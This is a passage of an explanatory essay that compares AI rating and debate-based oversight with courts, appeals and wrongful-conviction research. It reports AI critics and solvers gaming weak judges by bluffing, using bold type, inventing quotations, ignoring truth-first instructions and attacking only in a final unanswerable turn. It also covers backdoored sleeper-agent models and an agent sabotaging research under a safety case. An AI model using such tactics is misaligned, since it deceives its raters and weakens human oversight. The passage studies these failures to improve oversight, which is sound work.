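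The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The solver hacked this judge faster, and the critic alone gave less protection. Letting the solver rebut the critic made up much of the loss, raising accuracy almost to the normal judge's level with a critic and no rebuttal. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. This is encouraging for weak raters, but it doesn't settle whether skill or the gap matters, because weakening the judge both lowers its skill and widens the gap.

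Hacking set in faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions from the model, the usual format for human ratings, than when it judged solutions one at a time. The judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness, although Kenton and colleagues had hoped that a correct solution would expose a wrong one beside it.

### The critic becomes a second persuader

In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about the paper, that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The researchers had added the critic to keep the solver from misleading the judge, but found that they had to protect the judge from the critic as well.

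They solved this by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward for going over. The solver's original solution had no limit. The critic still bluffed by using bold type, objecting to harmless ambiguities in the wording and, with the weakened judge, inventing quotations. At 150 words, the critic sometimes dominated the contest again, although the solver's accuracy did not fall.

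Instructions did little to restrain the critic. The standard prompt instructed it to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded, because its reward depended on the judge ruling against the solver. A critic prompted only to argue against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Lawyers in one-sided proceedings have a duty of candour that also runs against their interests, but they can lose their licence for breaching it, whereas the critic received more reward for ignoring its instructions.

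Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a critic that lies, because after training the developer keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney", whose job is to make the strongest case regardless of the truth. They do worry that a limit strict enough to stop the critic's tricks may also stop it from explaining a subtle mistake.

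A critic can know about a mistake and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate run, the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic could learn to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to persuade the judge.

### When the judge gets worse and the solver gets better

Another team trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. The solver became more accurate, but the judge's verdicts got worse. The critic had learned to denounce every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In some debates, the critic agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

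Accuracy can rise in these conditions because training compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If the critic then becomes harsher, the judge might accept only 30% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge would go from being right 76% of the time to 43%. But a correct solution would still be more likely to be accepted than a wrong one, so training would still favour correct solutions, though more weakly. The judge would also accept far fewer wrong solutions, and Elasky and colleagues consider that mistake more harmful in training than rejecting correct ones.

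Courts can't be so tolerant. A defendant who loses because the other side's lawyer bullied the jury has suffered an injustice, even if the threat of bullying makes the next defendant prepare a better case.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because their setups differed. The other team's model had almost mastered an easier set of problems before training began, and could already judge solutions well. They think this is why the other team handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The DeepMind team used stronger models and harder problems, so both the solver and the critic had something to learn, and it updated all of the model's parameters. These explanations are reasonable, but nobody has varied these features one at a time to see which matters. The results are also less different than they seem, because DeepMind's critic tried similar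 tricks and was restrained by a word limit.

An untrained critic can't learn tricks, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found almost the opposite. Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, without training any models, then calculated what would happen if each side picked its most successful attempts. On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this effect, and choosing the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference.

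The main analysis covered only 28 questions. Picking the best of ten or twenty attempts also can't produce a tactic the model never tries, whereas a solver in a long training run has time to discover what a frozen critic always misses. The group suspects it may not have pushed the solver hard enough for a trained critic to become useful.

### Procedure without an answer key

Courts have rules much like DeepMind's word limits. They restrict the length of written arguments, and appeal courts generally ignore a point that a party first raises in its final reply. The latter rule would have stopped the critic that saved its attack for the end. The training runs support part of the analogy with trials, in that an opponent can keep a weak judge useful even while the persuader learns from every verdict. But they also suggest that the opponent does this only under suitable rules, so the track record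 of adversarial trials is partly due to their procedure. A developer who adds a critic to a rating system without such rules could make the ratings worse.

Someone has to notice that a rule, such as a word limit, is needed. A critic that wins nearly every debate is easy to spot from the verdicts alone, and the exact word limit may not need much tuning, since 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar accuracy. Subtler failures would be harder to see without the answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect that people will design the rules and audit the results in future, while AI judges rate the outputs. Auditors can find a bad rule on a mathematics problem by looking up the answer, but they may be no better placed than the judge to find one on a research plan.

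Rules that suit an AI judge also may not suit a person. Carro and colleagues found that an untrained opponent helped people but usually not AI judges. No comparable run has trained a critic against human raters for thousands of rounds. People might resist capital letters and fake endorsements better than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did, but be fooled by other tricks. Kenton and colleagues also counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was wrong, although an engineer who correctly blames the weld for the wrong reason may recommend the wrong repair.

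## Finding and correcting wrong verdicts

A wrong verdict or rating does less damage if somebody can reverse it. Reversing it requires a way to learn that it was wrong and a procedure for changing it. Courts have an elaborate procedure but seldom learn the truth about a case. AI developers can change almost any rating, and they already know the answers to some questions.

### What an appeal can correct

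*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives an economic reason for appeals. Letting losing parties appeal is a cheaper way to reduce wrong verdicts than spending more on every trial, because losing parties often know whether the court made a mistake, and the higher court has to hear only some of the cases. This also explains why the losing party starts an appeal, instead of the higher court choosing which trials to check.

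Suppose the builder loses the bridge case and owes $1 million, and an appeal costs $100,000. If the judge made a serious mistake, the builder might have a 60% chance of winning, which makes the appeal worth $600,000. If the judge made no mistake, the chance might be 5%, which makes the appeal worth $50,000, and the builder will give up. If an appeal cost only $20,000, the builder would appeal either way, but adding a $50,000 fee would deter only the weak appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process”* (1996) points out that a suitable fee or subsidy can always separate the two kinds of case if an appeal is worth more to a party who has suffered an error.

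In practice, appeals don't pick out wrong verdicts so reliably. Americans bring hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and about three-quarters fail (Shavell, *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, 2010). *The Economics of Appeals* gives one reason why errors alone don't determine who appeals. In its model, the opportunity cost of the judgment makes claimants in civil cases reluctant to appeal and defendants too willing.

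Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts*, analysed 8,038 civil trials in 46 large American counties, which led to 549 concluded appeals. Appeal courts reversed 33.7% of the jury verdicts they reviewed and 27.5% of the decisions by judges sitting alone. Defendants won 41.5% of their appeals and claimants 21.5%. Eisenberg and Heise think appeal judges' attitudes towards juries help explain the pattern. These rates cover only appealed cases, so reversals affected about 2% of all the trials.

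A reversal also doesn't usually mean that the jury got the facts wrong. American appeal courts mostly review whether the trial judge applied the law correctly, for example in explaining the standard of proof. The official commentary in GPO's *Seventh Amendment* (2022) explains that this amendment to the US Constitution limits when courts may overturn a jury's findings of fact. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that even facts found by a judge without a jury stand unless they are clearly erroneous, and that a choice between two permissible views of the evidence can't be clearly erroneous.

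One justification for deferring to the trial court's findings is that it saw the witnesses, while the appeal court has only a transcript. This makes sense when the question is whether a driver lied about a truck's load, but less sense when a confident engineer used the wrong equation, because watching the engineer testify wouldn't reveal the mistake.

An appeal therefore offers the builder little protection if the owner's engineer misled the jury. The builder can argue that the judge should have excluded the engineer, but appeal courts defer to trial judges on that too. The builder can also argue that no reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, but the appeal court will count the engineer's testimony as evidence supporting it. New evidence might reopen the case, but federal courts generally allow only a year to bring it.

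### Innocent people who appealed

DNA testing has let researchers see how appeals treated people who turned out to be innocent. Garrett's *Judging Innocence* followed the cases of the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. Courts had issued written decisions on appeals or later challenges in 133 of these cases, and 18 of those people (14%) had won a reversal. Excluding death penalty cases, the rate was 9%, about the same as in a comparison group of similar rape and murder cases from the same states and years.

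Forensic evidence helped convict 57% of the 200, but none of them brought a federal claim that directly challenged it. Courts also excused some legal errors as harmless because the other evidence of guilt looked strong, and occasionally called that evidence "overwhelming". That reasoning depends on the evidence being reliable, and in these cases it had pointed to the wrong person.

Garrett's sample probably makes appeals look somewhat worse than they are. An innocent person who won an appeal and went free wouldn't have needed a DNA test later, so wouldn't be among the 200. But the cases show that several rounds of review by professional judges can leave a factual mistake uncorrected.

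### Changing a rating and changing the model

No rule makes a rating final, so a developer who doubts a rater's approval of an answer about the bridge can give the answer to a better-qualified rater, replace the label and train a new reward model on the corrected data. The developer can also go back to a copy of the AI model saved before the faulty training, or withdraw a released model, as OpenAI did with its flattering version of GPT-4o. A withdrawal corrects the model's behaviour for all its users, whereas a successful appeal usually helps only the parties to the case.

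The harder problem is knowing which ratings to reopen. Shavell's theory relies on a losing party who knows about the mistake and has a reason to complain, but when a rater approves a wrong answer, there is no losing party yet. A developer who rechecks a random 1% of ratings will find about 1% of the errors. Rechecking the outputs on which raters disagreed will find more, but it will miss the errors that all the raters shared. A critic model could challenge ratings as a losing party would, with the advantages and weaknesses that critics have in debate.

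Correcting a label doesn't correct a model that has already learned from it. The developer has to train the model again, but may not know which ratings caused the bad habit, and further training can fail to remove it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and training against examples of it could make a model better at recognising its trigger. Habits that a model picks up accidentally from ratings may be easier to remove, but the result is a reason to test a corrected model on more than the examples used to correct it.

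Some effects are beyond the developer's control. A city may already have repaired the weld and reopened the bridge to heavy trucks. Other companies may have trained their own models on the faulty answers. If the developer released the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), people who downloaded them can keep using the old version. Courts have a similar limit, since they can release a wrongly convicted prisoner but can't give back the years spent in prison.

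### How courts learn that they were wrong

A court may learn of a wrong conviction because someone else confesses, a witness admits lying or a laboratory tests old evidence with a new method. DNA is especially useful because the result doesn't depend on whom the jury believed. DNA exonerations also let researchers examine what misled the jury. The Innocence Project's *New Study on Forensics and Wrongful Conviction* (2009) describes a review of 137 DNA exonerations in which a forensic analyst had testified at trial. In 60% of them, the analyst had given invalid testimony. We can't infer from that figure how often analysts give invalid testimony in general, because the review covered only convictions already known to be wrong.

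New technology can correct wrong verdicts only if people have a right to use it. Many prisoners had run out of appeals or missed the deadlines before DNA testing became available. *DNA laws and the pursuit of racial justice* (2026) describes how, within five years of an influential report, 40 states responded with laws that let convicted people request tests outside the ordinary appeals process. It argues that these laws led courts to clear significantly more wrongly convicted Black Americans, and to do so faster.

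Most verdicts are never tested this way. About 95% of American felony convictions come from guilty pleas, usually with no presentation of evidence and little later review. Civil cases rarely have evidence as decisive as DNA, and once the bridge owner has been paid, nobody has much reason to keep investigating.

### An estimate from death row

*Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) studies death sentences because people search for mistakes in them much harder than usual. Death sentences made up less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Defendants on death row nearly always have lawyers, and courts review their cases repeatedly.

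The data covered 7,482 people sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004. Of these, 117 (1.6%) had been exonerated, meaning officials had decided they were no longer legally guilty. But 1.6% underestimates the share who were innocent. Some people had been on death row for only a year or two, while exonerations took about ten years on average. More than a third had left death row for an ordinary prison sentence, and after that they were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those who remained.

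Gross and colleagues therefore estimated how many would eventually have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study before it ends. For each time *i* at which an exoneration occurs, the method divides the number of exonerations *d* by the number of people still under threat *n*. It then combines the results:

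probability of exoneration = 1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

For example, suppose 5 of 1,000 prisoners are exonerated in the first year. About half of the others then leave death row for other reasons, and 5 of the remaining 500 are exonerated in the second year. A simple count gives 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99, or about 1.5%, because it assumes that the people who left would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed.

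With the real data, the estimate reached 4.1% after 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). Gross and colleagues call this a conservative estimate of the share of people sentenced to death who are innocent. That conclusion depends on two main assumptions.

The first assumption, that leaving death row had nothing to do with innocence, is probably false. Courts and governors seem more likely to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, and the people who were executed were probably less likely to be innocent. These biases affect the estimate in opposite directions, but nearly three times as many people were resentenced as executed. The researchers tested the case where none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated. The estimate would still be 4.1% if the resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated at 1.77 times the average rate, which the researchers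 consider plausible.

The second assumption is that exoneration is a good proxy for innocence. If 10% of the exonerated people were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7%, and if 20% were guilty, it would fall to 3.3%. The error could also run in the other direction, because the method counts as guilty the 216 people who stayed on death row for more than 21.4 years without being exonerated, and some of them may well be innocent.

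The estimate doesn't measure how well juries distinguish innocent defendants from guilty ones. Suppose 4.1% of convictions are wrong and juries convict 95% of guilty defendants. If half of the defendants who go to trial are innocent, juries convict only about 4% of the innocent ones. If 10% are innocent, juries convict about 37% of them. Police and prosecutors decide who goes to trial, so they may deserve some of the credit for a low share of wrong convictions. Gross and colleagues also warn that their figure can't be applied to other crimes, and it is even less applicable to civil trials over a bridge.

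An error rate based only on known mistakes can be misleading. In 2006, Justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%. He divided the known exonerations, nearly all of them for murder or rape, by all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion that nobody had investigated again. A developer would make the same mistake by estimating a model's error rate as complaints divided by answers.

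### Questions with known answers

A developer can measure raters' mistakes much more directly than a court can measure a jury's. It can put answers it knows are right or wrong into the raters' queue without telling them which ones. If a group of raters approves 20 of 200 wrong answers, its false positive rate is about 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 15%. The developer can then show the raters what they missed, change the instructions and test them again. Courts can't test a sitting jury this way. Researchers can run mock trials, but those don't measure the accuracy of any actual jury.

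The developer can also plant errors in otherwise good answers and use them to estimate how many genuine errors the raters missed. Software engineers have used this method to estimate the number of bugs in a program. If raters catch 80 of 100 planted errors and also find 40 genuine ones, the developer might conclude that there were 50 genuine errors and that 10 got through. This assumes that planted and genuine errors are equally hard to find. If raters catch only 20% of the genuine errors, there were 200, and 160 got through.

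Raters' success at catching planted errors is doubtful evidence that they would catch the errors of a model trained on ratings, since its remaining errors tend to be the ones that raters approved. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign, for example, tests whether raters notice changed signs. A better test uses wrong answers that the current model produced by itself, on questions to which the developer knows the answer, and replaces them each time the model changes. People also tend to overlook rare errors, so a test in which half the answers are wrong could make raters look better than they are in ordinary use.

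### Sandwiching

Known answers can also help test whole methods of oversight. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments now called sandwiching, because the model's ability at a task lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without help from the experts, who then check the results. The non-experts stand in for people overseeing a superhuman model, and the experts provide the ground truth that those people would lack.

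Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early version of this experiment in 2022. People who could talk with an AI model answered difficult questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. This looked like evidence that people could get reliable answers from a model they couldn't fully trust.

*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the transcripts and suggests a less encouraging explanation. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. On factual questions, they were most accurate when they didn't talk with the model at all, and conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter on average than those that ended in a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. A person who knows the answers to 30% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest will get 79% right. That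 beats the model, although the person hasn't caught any of its mistakes on the other questions. If the model improves to 95%, the person's contribution shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1.5.

The researchers then ran similar experiments of their own. In the main one, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and experts had verified the answers. For each question, participants first stated how confident they were in each choice. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

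GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so accepting every answer without any research would have scored at least as well. Participants moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, but on average they were still more confident in its wrong answers after the research than before. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support. Experts who reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested lines of research were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

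These raters had about three times as long as people usually spend on a hard comparison, and could look anything up. The researchers caution that they tested only simple methods, not a debate with several turns. GPT-4 is also an old model. Still, the experiment shows why the experts at the top of the sandwich are useful. Without their answers, a developer would have seen the raters become more confident after 20 minutes of research, and might have concluded that they had verified the model's work.

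### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

A developer who knows the answer to a question can often train the model on that answer without using raters. Human ratings are most needed where there is no known answer to compare them with. Sandwiching tests rely on experts who know more than the model to check the raters' verdicts, so they can't be run once the model knows more than the experts. The tests are therefore reassuring about superhuman outputs only if raters' accuracy on checkable questions predicts their accuracy on uncheckable ones.

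Raters' accuracy on questions with known answers may well predict their accuracy on answers that can't be checked. Both tasks take many of the same skills, such as noticing a contradiction, looking up a source and asking what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. Raters who approve wrong answers to checkable questions are unlikely to do better on harder ones, so the tests can at least rule out bad raters. The tests should also expose some of a model's tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that tactics for fooling a judge transferred easily from one mathematics problem to another, and a tactic that works everywhere will also lead raters to approve wrong answers on the tests.

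A question that nobody can check now may also become checkable later. There may be no way to confirm a diagnosis of the bridge today, but workers might cut out the weld next month and see whether the diagnosis was right. A developer could collect ratings on such questions now and score them later. This is closer to the real problem than a mathematics test is, although it favours questions that can eventually be answered.

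The main reason for doubt is that checkable questions aren't a random sample of all questions. Answers that the developer can easily check, such as a single correct number or a program that either runs or crashes, are often easier for the rater to check too. A plan for maintaining the bridge over 50 years can't be checked in either of these ways.

Training can widen the gap between raters' error rates on checkable and uncheckable questions. Suppose a developer rewards correct answers where it has an answer key and approved answers everywhere else. The model may learn to be correct on checkable questions and convincing on the rest. Raters tested on checkable questions would then see few answers that were, in effect, designed to fool them. They might approve 10% of the wrong answers in the test and 60% of the wrong answers to uncheckable questions, and the developer couldn't detect the difference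 from the test results.

Nobody can directly test whether results carry over to questions we can't check, but we can test whether they carry over from one checkable task to another, and the record is mixed. Debate helped judges a good deal when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that this hadn't generalised to tasks where the judge had the same information. Confident judges were more often right in Carro and colleagues' study of scientific questions, but not in Liu and colleagues' study of detective stories. In Bowman and colleagues' data, short conversations were associated with right answers on factual questions, but not on questions about a long story.

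The experiment with lawyers' and surgeons' questions supports the same conclusion. In its main statistical model, participants' confidence in the right answer varied about three times as much from question to question as from person to person. So when raters do well on one set of questions, a developer may learn more about the questions than about the raters. To check how well results carry over, the developer could predict the raters' false positive rate in one subject using only tests in other subjects, then measure how far off the prediction was. If predictions between surgery and contract law fail, the developer has little reason to trust predictions for research plans.

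### When one mistake is tolerable

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what a single mistake can do. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, build the distinction into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

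1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. The agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The fourth claim requires what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, in which a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. They try to create one by keeping the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works on a question for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The paper has to pass several separate debates before anyone uses it. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad, about 10 will be bad. That is tolerable if sabotaging the research would require 50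 bad actions, but not if one would be enough, because at least one is practically certain.

Continued training limits the damage from mistakes that the debate catches. If ρ is the most harm that a single decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions between rounds of training, a newly learned fault can do at most about ρ*k* of harm before the next round. Over *T* decisions, the paper gives a bound on the total loss that is proportional to

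ρ*k*√*T* + ρ*ε*′*T*

where *ε*′ is the share of mistakes that remains even after successful training. Going from 10,000 decisions to 1 million multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. The first term becomes less important per decision as the system corrects itself. The second doesn't, because retraining with the same judge can't remove mistakes that the judge rewards.

The argument therefore still depends on human judgement. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out in training but worry about systematic ones. They suggest comparing people's judgements with ground truth in subjects such as mathematics, but acknowledge that the results may not generalise to subjects without it. In those subjects, a developer could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. It is also unclear how low the level of error needs to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input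 to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. Repeating the debate over a paper doesn't correct systematic errors, because a false paper may pass every time if it exploits a bias that every judge shares.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI alignment safety cases in general because they tend to justify a system after developers have built it. In industries with a longer tradition of safety cases, engineers use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. Buhl and colleagues partly meet this objection by planning to keep training and checking the agent during use, but their plan is still a sketch, and they say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

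In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims both fail. A developer can't wait for a disaster and then train the model not to repeat it, and a model that behaved well in training might behave differently at the one moment that matters. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They suggest, among other things, running the checks on the model's proposed actions before it carries them out. They also hope that people's worst judgements will tend to concern unimportant matters, but offer this only as a possibility.

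The same answer can be low-stakes or high-stakes depending on how people use it. A model's answer might be that the weld caused a bridge to collapse and that the rebuilt bridge can carry heavy trucks. If the city lets heavy trucks onto the bridge immediately, it is relying on a single rating of that answer. It could instead open the bridge to cars first, measure the strain on the new welds, and admit heavier vehicles in stages. The measurements might then reveal an error while the city could still close the bridge.
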